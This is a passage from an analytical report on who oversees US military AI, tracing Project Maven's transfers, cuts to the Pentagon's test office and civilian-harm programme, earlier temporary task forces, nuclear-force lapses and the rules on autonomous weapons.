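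A smaller cell has less time to examine each decision. At the goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, 20 people who shared the work equally and did nothing else would each have 72 seconds per decision. The 2,000 people in Iraq were expensive, but some of them presumably caught mistakes, and nobody has published a comparison of how many mistakes the larger and smaller groups catch.

### What happened when Maven changed hands

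While the original team ran Maven, responsibility was easy to trace. The team's chief answered to the deputy secretary and, as technical monitor for all the team's contracts, judged day to day whether the companies had delivered. A contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested the algorithms continuously as part of the 90-day development cycle. This arrangement was quick, but it made the person most eager to field the software the main judge of the work.

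The Project Maven team's weak point was record-keeping. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. It found that the team had monitored them successfully using its own methods, but had never formally documented them. The inspectors warned that monitoring could lapse as the programme grew and people left. Probasco reads the report as praise, which is fair for contract monitoring, but the inspectors did not assess whether the algorithms worked.

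After the inspectors discussed their recommendations with the team in October 2021, the team gave them a description of roles, a standard operating procedure, an acquisition guide and a memo setting out requirements for the coming transfer. The inspectors closed the recommendation that these documents addressed. They had also recommended that the Pentagon's acquisition chief consider whether other programmes should adopt the team's methods, and that recommendation was still open when the report came out. The permanent overseer and the temporary team complemented each other, since the team had invented the methods and the inspectors made sure they would outlast it.

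The transfer split Maven between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, and the new CDAO. The NGA was to receive the labelled data, the algorithms, the platform and the "test and evaluation capabilities", its director told Breaking Defense (2022). A late federal budget delayed the official handover until January 2023, according to C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*. The CDAO paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. Oversight went to the under secretary for intelligence, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate Maven AI capabilities into workflows* (2023). That office had been running the project, so its staff would now be checking how others handled a system they had built themselves.

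This division of work was sensible in that NGA knew imagery, the CDAO knew data, and the under secretary's office knew Maven. But an officer who received a wrong target summary in 2023 might have had to work out whether the fault lay in an NGA vision model, a text function under the CDAO or Palantir's platform, and then find the right office to tell. NGA had also received the testing capabilities, although it was now producing the vision models. It could have separated its testers from its developers, but the transfer alone did not make testing more independent than it had been under the original team.

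Maven's funding became steadier before it was any clearer who was responsible for the work. NGA made its part of Maven a program of record from 7 November 2023, after nine months of work that Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) calls intensive. The Maven Smart System did not get a similar decision until March 2026, and in 2024 Probasco described the corps's version as still lacking guaranteed long-term money.

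The shared name adds to the confusion. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in May 2025 that "NGA Maven" had 20,000 active users, who reached it through more than 35 tools. CSIS gives the same number of users for the Maven Smart System. The two groups may overlap almost completely, but an overseer would want to know which users depended on which office's product.

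Outside inspectors returned to Maven in September 2024, when DoD OIG announced that it would assess, jointly with NGA's own inspector general, how effectively the agency had integrated the programme (*Project Announcement*, 2024). DoD OIG dates the finished report to 10 February 2026, 17 months later and 18 days before the Iran campaign began. The report is classified, and the public listing for Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026) shows only that it makes one recommendation, which remains open. Within a month of the report, the deputy secretary ordered responsibility for the Maven Smart System to move again. Developers working in 90-day cycles could have completed five rounds of changes during the evaluation. This sort of review is therefore too slow to catch a faulty model, but it can examine whether an agency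 manages its models properly.

### From Maven to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

Allen predicted in 2017 that Maven's success would inspire a hundred copies. The Pentagon did set up more AI bodies, but they had broader tasks and less tangible results.

The deputy secretary created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, again by memo, to spread AI across the whole department. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who had directed Maven, became its first head. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its defence act for 2019. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission, with Robert Work as his deputy, and it published its final report in March 2021.

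The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to become the Pentagon's "AI Accelerator", a hub of expertise that would help the armed services develop their own applications. In *Chapter 2* of its final report, the commission also called for AI teams at every combatant command, a senior steering committee, and at least $8 billion a year for AI research, up from roughly $1.5 billion at the time. It wanted the foundations in place by 2025.

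The commission closed in October 2021, and the following year the Pentagon merged the center into the new CDAO. The merger may have been a good idea, since it let one office handle both data and AI. But the commission was no longer there to check whether the CDAO was carrying out its recommendations for the center, or to report in 2025 on the Pentagon's progress. Some of its members and staff continued their work at a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which lacked the commission's official standing. Work was already disappointed in 2021, when he said of the AI competition, "We have not organized ourselves to win," four years after he had founded Maven.

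Task Force Lima had a more cautious purpose. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set it up inside the CDAO in August 2023 to study where the Pentagon could use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, and what the risks were. In a Stars and Stripes opinion piece, Patrick McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, credits it with taking a "clear-eyed look" at the technology and helping to set sensible boundaries, but he does not identify a project that the task force stopped or changed.

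When Lima closed in December 2024, the Pentagon named the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell as its successor. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes the cell's job as driving the use of AI models in weapons development, command and control, intelligence and administration. The contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google followed in July 2025. Lima had weighed the risks, but its successor's main purpose was to get models into use. Applying Lima's findings was not the cell's main purpose, though other parts of the CDAO could still do so.

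The speed of temporary bodies can depend on avoiding a security check. For example, US naval forces in the Middle East created Task Force 59 in 2021 to bring drones and AI into their operations. CSIS reports that between exercises, the companies it worked with changed hardware every month and software every week. The companies owned the drones and ran the AI on commercial computers, then sent the results one way into military networks. They therefore didn't need the security approval required to run software on those networks, which routinely takes 6 to 18 months.

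CSIS considers that approval a poor way to protect networks, and quotes the Navy's chief information officer as agreeing, so skipping it wasn't necessarily reckless. A one-way link also limits the damage that faulty software can do. But anyone building a targeting system this way would have to replace the missing check with a better one. When CSIS wrote in 2023, there was also no Navy office responsible for buying what Task Force 59 had successfully developed, and setting one up would probably have taken years.

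### A temporary answer to roadside bombs

The Pentagon had faced the same difficulty before, with roadside bombs in Iraq. The Army formed a small task force in 2003 to find ways to defeat them. In February 2006 a Pentagon directive turned the task force into the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, which reported to the deputy secretary of defense and had its own large fund from Congress. On paper, the organization was close to ideal for moving fast, because it had an urgent task, a powerful patron and money it could spend quickly.

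The Government Accountability Office credited the organisation with progress but repeatedly found problems in its management. In 2009 the auditors reported that neither the organisation nor the armed services knew everything the Pentagon was doing about the bombs, which made it hard to avoid duplication. They also found that the organisation had trouble handing its projects to the services, partly because its timetable didn't fit their slower budget cycle. In 2012 they were still asking for a full account of the work and for goals that would show whether it was succeeding.

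By then the organisation had lasted longer than the American combat mission in Iraq. The Pentagon made it a permanent agency in 2015, and in 2016 it became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction among other threats. The move gave it an institutional home, but it no longer answered directly to the deputy secretary. Bombs of this kind were still in use, so there was a reasonable case for keeping the expertise. But the organisation became permanent because it had lasted, years after the auditors first asked for better records and clearer goals, and somebody could have settled these questions at the start.

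### Building and checking

| Body | Founding document | Life | Main job | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven's team | Deputy secretary's memo | 2017 to 2022–23 | Building | NGA and the CDAO divided the work |
| Joint AI Center | Deputy secretary's memo | 2018 to 2022 | Building | The CDAO absorbed it |
| National Security Commission on AI | Act of Congress | 2018 to 2021 | Advising | No successor in government |
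| Task Force Lima | Deputy secretary's memo | 2023 to 2024 | Assessing | The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell |
| AI Rapid Capabilities Cell | Pentagon decision | From 2024 | Deploying | Contracts with four AI companies in 2025 |
| Explosive-device organisation | Pentagon directive | 2006 to 2016 | Building and coordinating | The Defense Threat Reduction Agency |

The bodies that built something had the clearest successes. Maven's team and Task Force 59 produced software and drones that people wanted to use. The commission and Task Force Lima produced advice that others were free to ignore, and neither had the power to halt a system. Because none of these bodies was a full overseer, their record provides substantial evidence about whether temporary teams can build military AI but very little about whether they can oversee it.

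There are reasons to expect temporary bodies to be worse at policing than at building. A builder can leave behind a working product, but a checker is needed for as long as the system is in use, because a model that passed every test one year may fail after an update the next. A builder also benefits from a senior official's favour, whereas a checker sometimes has to displease that official. An office that dislikes a temporary checker's questions can wait for it to close. When a checker prevents an accident, it has nothing to show Congress, so it is harder to argue for extending it.

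Temporary bodies suit some kinds of oversight. An investigation of a single accident has a natural end, and outsiders who will soon return to their careers may be freer to criticise than permanent staff. But much depends on who controls the findings. The Pentagon's leaders have been able to withhold those on the Minab school strike. The commission on AI was in a stronger position because Congress had created it by law, and it published its report while Work, one of its leaders, openly criticised the department he had helped to run.

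Temporary builders also affect how well later overseers can work, because they decide at the start what the system records. Kreps advises recording the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence with every AI-assisted recommendation, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. Adding such records to a system with 20,000 users is much harder than designing them in while the team has six people. Maven's founding memo specified the first task, the length of a development cycle and the date of the first progress report, but did not mention logs, error rates or what the team should hand over when it closed.

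## Do permanent oversight bodies keep their strength?

Maven has outlasted the team that built it, as military systems tend to do, and it needs checking for as long as it is in use. That is the simplest argument for a standing body, which has its own staff and money, a legal basis that the people it oversees cannot change alone, and no end date.

Permanent staff can also build knowledge of past failures. Between 2013 and 2022, RAND, the Joint Staff, military inspectors and others published nine studies that dealt with how US forces harm civilians. The studies made 68 recommendations, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's (2026) review of the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan. Each study ended once it was written, and the Pentagon took until August 2022 to put 61 of the recommendations into one plan with a timetable.

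A standing body is also harder to wait out than a task force, provided it survives and still has someone free to ask questions.

### How long do agencies live?

Two well-known studies of American agencies give nearly opposite answers. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 federal agencies in his 1923 sample, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. That is a loss of about one agency in 300 each year.

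The political scientist David Lewis studied agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), he found that 62 percent of them had since ended.

The two disagree largely because of how they chose their samples. Kaufman began with agencies that had already survived their early years, and because he compared two dates, he missed any agency created and closed between them. Suppose a government founded 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1950. Kaufman's method would record 40 new agencies and no closures, while Lewis's would record a closure rate of 60 percent.

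The findings also depend on what counts as the end of an agency. Kaufman counted an agency as alive if he could still recognise it as the same organisation after moves and changes of name, while Lewis counted it as terminated if a reorganisation left little of the original. Cases like the Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories carried on under new management, are hard to classify.

A new office for military AI would resemble the young agencies Lewis followed more than those that had already lasted until 1923. Lewis also found that political turnover was a major cause of termination, so such an office may be most at risk when its founders' opponents take power. But neither study measured whether the surviving agencies could still do their jobs, and both would count an office with one employee left as surviving.

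### The Pentagon's test office

On paper, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is one of the best protected overseers in the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk, Congress created the office in 1983, and the president nominates its director, subject to Senate confirmation. Operational tests examine whether a weapon is useful in combat, a standard that can be harder to meet than its technical specifications. The armed services run most of the tests, while the office approves the test plans and reports on the results. A major programme normally cannot enter full production until the director has reported to Congress.

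The office had also started to prepare for AI. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which gave testers a common set of rules.

Five months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office by more than half. He wrote in a memo of 27 May, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. Military Times (2025) reports that the office had 94 people before the order, which left it 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had seven days to make the change, according to Kane and Chaudhry. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and misconduct, points out that the memo also ended the office's authority to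 hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian positions before and after the cut. Some of these positions may have been vacant.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
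| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office regained a quarter of the lost positions within about seven months, mostly in space and cyber. Land warfare had the most staff before the cut and has barely recovered.

The office also oversees fewer programmes, down from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cut doesn't explain all 92 removals. The number of programmes per civilian position rose from about three before the cut to nearly six just after it. Even with the shorter list, it was just under four in January 2026.

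The officers who assess individual programmes told the auditors that they had received too many programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They feared that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. These officers have lost colleagues and so have a reason to stress the damage, but the rising workload supports their account.

For AI, the lost expertise may matter more than the number of programmes. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. A larger staff might not have solved this problem, since such models are hard for anyone to test. But an officer who has just taken over two unfamiliar weapons has little time to work out how to test a general-purpose model.

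The legal duty also has gaps that could leave some AI uncovered. It covers major acquisition programmes, meaning those above certain cost thresholds or designated as major by the director or the secretary. Inexpensive software can influence many strikes without reaching such a threshold. Test officers also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. GAO therefore asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee programmes that use this route.

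The word "non-statutory" in Hegseth's memo shows the limits of what a statute protects. He kept the office and its legal duties but cut the people who carried them out. The Pentagon has since gone further. Its January 2026 AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute.

### The centre that the law requires

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has an even more explicit legal guarantee, because Congress required the defense secretary to operate it in the defense act for 2023. An earlier law requires a senior civilian official to "develop, coordinate, and oversee compliance with" a policy on civilian casualties. The 2022 plan was supposed to carry out these duties through 133 actions under 11 objectives, all by the end of September 2025.

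The Department of Defense Inspector General judged that, as of February 2025, most of the plan's 11 objectives were "mostly complete" and the rest partly complete. The Pentagon had hired specialists, issued a department-wide policy and begun to teach staff how to avoid misidentifying targets. But by July the inspectors rated all 11 objectives at risk because some offices had stopped work.

The decline began while Hegseth was deciding what to do with the programme. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that in early 2025 he offered commanders three choices: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, which kept the most people. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three choices and asked to keep everything.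 The Army's civilian leadership wanted to end the programme.

Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but the wider programme had already shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had gone from 16 specialists to one by the time the war with Iran began, although it had said it needed at least nine. A steering committee of senior officials had met seven times since December 2022, but its last known meeting was in December 2024. The Army also stopped paying for a platform that would have stored standard records of civilian harm.

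The platform was meant to serve three of the nine purposes the law gives the centre. Its cancellation is particularly relevant to AI because, without consistent records, investigators will find it hard to compare strikes that used AI with those that did not. However, user tests had found the unfinished platform unusable, so continued funding would not have guaranteed a working one.

According to the centre's own figures, published in the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), it had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine at the end of September. The report calls this a reduction of about two thirds, but it is more than three quarters.

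The centre was working on the Maven Smart System at the time. It had developed a map layer for targeting and planning that shows staff where civilians live and what they depend on. It also built an AI assistant that drew on its library of civilian-harm guidance. According to the centre, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an 18th Airborne Corps exercise. This is the centre's report on its own product, and the figure measures speed, not accuracy. Three other corps asked for access. A tool like this could help with the trade-off between tempo and checking, but its developers lost most of their colleagues in the same year.

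Whether the Pentagon broke the law is in dispute. The inspectors wrote that it "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which the law requires. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that the department was complying because it had named the senior official and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors answered that the law also lists what the official and the centre must do. Colby rejected their call for a plan to ensure compliance, and the recommendation remains unresolved.

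The centre's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the inspectors' review was a "whitewash" because it played down the destruction of the programme. The Joint Staff, by contrast, asked the inspectors to delete several criticisms. Some of these criticisms concerned the period before the cuts. The steering committee had not specified which offices were responsible for which actions until the plan's final year, and it relied largely on the offices' own reports to track progress. Hegseth's department therefore weakened an overseer that was already struggling to do its job.

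It is harder to say how many deaths the cuts caused. Central Command had warned in a memo that the cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", and the strike on the Minab school fits that warning. But the wrong database entry was years old, and earlier specialists had not corrected it either. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that a full team would have had a better chance of noticing the school.

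### From Minot to Malmstrom

The nuclear forces also declined after the Cold War, even though few missions had more rules and inspections. In 1992 the Air Force closed Strategic Air Command, which had run its nuclear bombers and missiles, and divided the work among commands with many other responsibilities. Nuclear duty no longer offered the best careers, and senior officers gave it less attention.

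On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot were supposed to load a B-52 bomber with 12 cruise missiles carrying dummy warheads, but six of the missiles had nuclear warheads. The people who moved the missiles did not make the required checks, and a member of the flight crew examined only the missiles on one wing, which happened to be the ones with dummy warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the mistake until about 36 hours after the loading.

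The safeguards that failed at Minot all still existed on paper. Locks would probably have prevented anyone from setting off the warheads, but the Air Force had lost track of six nuclear weapons without noticing. In March 2008 the Pentagon disclosed that it had also mistakenly shipped fuse assemblies for nuclear missiles to Taiwan in place of helicopter batteries. That June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general.

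Gates also turned to a temporary task force, led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger. In September 2008 it reported that the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission had declined severely, and it recommended putting the nuclear forces under one command. In August 2009 the Air Force activated Global Strike Command, a permanent organisation, to fix the problems the task force had found.

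The repair was incomplete. In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests. Their commanders had come to expect perfect scores and used them to judge who deserved promotion. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an internal review and an independent one, and published the results that November.

The reviewers found too few people, old equipment and poor morale. Three missile bases had been sharing one set of specialised tools for attaching warheads, and crews sent the tools to each other by courier. The reviewers also criticised the inspections, which had become so demanding that units spent time preparing for them that they needed for their work. The checks added after Minot had therefore created a new problem, and the tests at Malmstrom mostly measured the pressure to pass them.

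Hagel responded by proposing to raise spending on the nuclear forces by about 10 percent a year for five years and by setting up a group under the deputy secretary to follow the reforms. Officials had to show whether each change had worked as intended, which was better than counting completed tasks.

The forces recovered partly because nobody could deny the failures and Gates was prepared to end careers over them. They also still had thousands of trained people and detailed rules to rebuild from. Most importantly, presidents and Congress agreed that the mission mattered, so they debated how to restore it. The civilian-harm programme had a small staff and a defense secretary who doubted its purpose, so it had much less to help it recover.

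The programme may still follow part of the same path. In April 2026, after the Minab strike and questions from Congress, Colby proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff. That is 35 percent of its former size, the level nine commanders had chosen more than a year earlier. Several officials told ProPublica that the same commanders supported the proposal. But replacing the experts who left in between will take time. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation in September when a civilian-protection group it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters.

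### How a body loses force without closing

Staff cuts are the easiest loss to see because anyone can count the vacant posts, but a new budget can't quickly undo the damage. The inspectors found that 14 parts of the Pentagon had struggled to hire and train civilian-harm specialists in the first place, partly because the department had no established career path in the field.

Funding can be a weak point for oversight bodies even when the sums are small. The civilian-protection centre cost $7 million a year, and ProPublica puts the whole programme at about $80 million. A budget that small hardly affects the Pentagon's finances, but it also has few powerful defenders. A single contract can matter more than the total budget. The operational test office kept its test data in a contractor-managed repository, and when work on a support contract stopped, access to it was disrupted for about two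 months.

An overseer can keep its staff and budget but lose its access. Test officers told the auditors that a reduction in secure workspace had made it harder to examine classified programmes. Policy officials refused to let the inspector general's team watch a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the civilian-harm plan. The inspector general met this resistance despite having strong legal rights to information, so a newer office for AI could expect at least as much.

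Independence is the hardest loss to measure. The centre belonged to the Army. The Army secretary proposed eliminating or sharply reducing it, and Army officials stopped its data platform. The policy office led the steering committee and was legally required to oversee compliance, but its acting head also proposed major cuts. Hegseth chose a Navy testing official to lead the operational test office through its reorganisation. Because that office judges the Navy's tests, the choice could weaken its independence, even if the official is well qualified and fair.

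Safeguards can also weaken in ways that no budget table would show. In the nuclear case, the airmen at Minot had the access, authority and written instructions to catch the mistake, but they had stopped treating the checks as important.

### What a statute leaves behind

Defenders of statutory bodies can reply that these examples partly support them, because much of the public evidence for the decline exists because a law required someone to collect it. The inspector general's team began its evaluation in October 2024, under the administration that wrote the civilian-harm plan. It published the evaluation 19 months later, under the next administration, which dismantled much of the plan. A temporary review set up by the earlier defense secretary could easily have ended with his term.

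The law also requires the centre to publish a yearly account of its activities. According to the Department of War, the account that recorded the fall from 40 people to nine cost about $2,450 to produce. During that year, the remaining staff collected the programme's guidance and training material in a library for the whole department and completed a classified study of the air campaign in Yemen. A successor could therefore build on this work, but it would still need people to review targets.

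Legislators have used this evidence. Ten Democrats cited the inspector general's review in a letter to Hegseth, ProPublica reports. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* describes a hearing at which Representative Adam Smith told Army leaders, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." The Pentagon had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the requirement for the centre. Unless Congress repeals it, officials have to keep arguing about whether nine people are enough and can't simply say the job is over.

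However, someone has to enforce a legal duty, and a commentary in War on the Rocks argues that Congress can make a disobedient administration comply only by using its powers over money, oversight and impeachment. In response to recent defence laws, the administration has said it doesn't believe Congress has the authority to limit its power. If the majority in Congress supports the president, a statutory overseer may have to wait years for help, while the software it was meant to check keeps changing.

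The wait may now be shorter. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026. They will take over the defence committees in January 2027, and Smith is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee. He could then question officials under an existing law and press for money to carry it out, though the president could veto a spending bill. If the oversight body were a task force that had already closed, there would be no such legal duty for him to enforce.

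## Who oversees military AI in the United States now?

Most of the people who check military AI in the United States work for Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, who is also in charge of spreading its use. The Pentagon put the CDAO, its central AI office, inside his organisation in August 2025. The CDAO runs Maven, contains the small office that develops the department's AI safeguards, and is supposed to lead an evaluation team that Congress ordered. Outside his organisation, the operational test office also checks military AI, but it has about half the positions it had in early 2025. Inspectors, auditors and the defence committees in Congress mostly get involved after the fact, and the committees change hands in January 2027.

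### Maven's new home

On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that reorganised Maven. The memo moved Maven's administration and oversight from NGA, the imagery agency, to the CDAO. It also gave Michael's organisation the role of authorising official, who decides whether a system is secure enough to run on military networks. Officials were given almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop, which obtained a copy of the memo.

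NGA was an imperfect overseer because it made vision models for Maven, but it was at least separate from the agency expanding the platform. Now one under secretary's staff expand Maven, oversee it and judge its security. A dispute between two agencies would probably have gone to the deputy secretary, whereas Michael can settle disputes within his own organisation.

The program office fairly clearly prioritises expanding Maven and delivering it to users. CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, a short biography of Maven's program director, describes her job as enabling the "seamless expansion and integration" of the system. The memo also allows Michael's organisation to change the timetable for any transition task that would "negatively impact delivery" of Maven to its users.

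The Army handles the buying for Maven. Feinberg ordered officials to move every Maven contract to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir, a standing set of terms under which any part of the Pentagon can place orders. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon's New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) reports that the Army signed the agreement in July 2025 and that it can run for ten years, with a ceiling of $10 billion. The ceiling does not commit the Army to spend any particular amount. Maven's previous contract, from 2024, began at $480 million, and the Pentagon later raised it to nearly $1.3 billion.

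A buyer can oversee a company by refusing to pay until it hands over logs or test results. But the Army says it made the agreement to buy faster and more cheaply, and it has been one of Maven's keenest users, so it has little reason to do this.

It isn't clear who owns Maven. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes a platform that the government owns and Palantir developed, while Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, has called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". The two may be describing different parts of Maven, such as the government's algorithms and the company's interface. Ownership matters for oversight because the government can inspect software it owns, but can inspect licensed software only on the terms it negotiated.

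The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it finished the transition on time. In August, an official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the transition as something Feinberg had ordered. The program office has a director, so part of the work is done, but whether NGA has handed over everything else is unknown.

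Funding was also unsettled. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to widen access to Maven. Banner and Backbone's defence technology newsletter, *This Week in Palantalk*, reported on 10 November that a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, and that one analyst expected the defence spending bill to be delayed until early 2027.

None of this slowed the spread of the system. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper. On 1 October, the day after the deadline, a new licence opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems and was expanding into logistics, force readiness, supply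 chains and budget data. Testing how well Maven recognises launchers would not show whether its ammunition figures are accurate.

The program office may not keep Maven for long. Feinberg also asked Michael for a plan to speed up Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to link its sensors, weapons and commanders. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* reports that the plan would consider making a new office for that project Maven's "permanent home", and that the CDAO would lead Maven only until the Pentagon approved the plan. Another move would be Maven's third since 2022.

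Permanence also has drawbacks for the system. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven became so successful because it had very little structure, and that it would have grown more slowly if it had become a program of record earlier. She thinks the status is mainly a signal for the armed services to start organising training and maintenance. She also said that Maven was entering areas where Congress would want more oversight. One such area, according to a former senior defense official, would be a move from having Maven propose targets for humans to review to having commanders run the targeting itself on the platform.

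### What the rules on autonomous weapons cover

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons. The department first issued it in 2012. The 2023 update left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, interprets this to mean that nobody has to control the weapon by hand, but a human must, for example, assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

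The directive also gives senior officials the power to stop a weapon. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve it. Officials review it again before anyone uses it in operations, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

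Congress has gradually made such waivers harder to hide. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting one, explain why, and estimate how long it will last. Earlier acts require a briefing after any change to the directive. They also require yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. But Basumallik and colleagues found that the Pentagon need not send a new notice when a waiver runs past its expected end.

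Maven probably falls outside these reviews because it is decision support. That makes the recent argument about the directive slightly odd, since NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places the directive at the centre of a debate on whether the government has the right guardrails for bombing with AI.

President Trump reopened the directive on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the defense secretary to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A yearly review suits a fast-moving technology, but it also gives anyone who dislikes a safeguard a regular chance to remove it.

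Reactions depended on what people expected the update to contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum for reasons that included the updated policies and more technical staff (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). A week later, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite (Gallego, 2026). He was worried about any version that shortened testing or limited human judgment. One of the six questions his office published was whether an adversary could deliberately cause an accident with an American autonomous weapon to turn a host country against US bases.

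Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The Pentagon's revision was still pending when the article appeared in late July. The deadline has since passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version presumably still applies. If officials have changed it privately, they are required to brief the defence committees, in which case a few members of Congress may know more than the public.

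The memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars and calls for AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigned no office or money to this work, while requiring the armed forces to deploy new models within about a month. It also ordered standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside experts, both of which would help if Congress paid for them. It keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but in that passage the phrase refers to protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not to the accuracy of strikes.

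### Who can waive a test?

The Barrier Removal Board, which Hegseth created in his AI strategy of January 2026, can waive non-statutory requirements on contracting, hiring and testing. He had good reason to want one, because security approval for software on military networks can take 12 to 18 months, and by then the company has often replaced the version under review. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting an approval in under six months. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon's testing but think many of the barriers the department removed should have gone long ago.

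They object that two different checks can look like the same delay. Security approval checks whether a program endangers the network, while capability evaluation checks whether it works. They would speed up the first but never relax the second, because a model can pass a security review and still confuse fuel trucks with missile launchers. The limits on the board's powers depend on whether Congress wrote a requirement into law, not on this distinction, and Congress has legislated on only some of the tests that matter for AI.

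It isn't clear whether the board's power covers the reviews in Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute and has its own waiver process. Congress could prevent cuts that it foresaw. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a section that bars the defense secretary from eliminating certain cyber testing teams without first giving Congress a certification. Another section limits spending on the project to link sensors and weapons until he provides a framework for measuring its progress.

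The Pentagon also missed the strategy's July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, and by mid-August it had not reported on their status. The demonstrations would have shown whether removing barriers had produced working systems.

### Three bodies that Congress ordered

The defence act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Sections 1533 to 1535 require the Pentagon to create an evaluation team, a task force on test environments and a committee on future AI.

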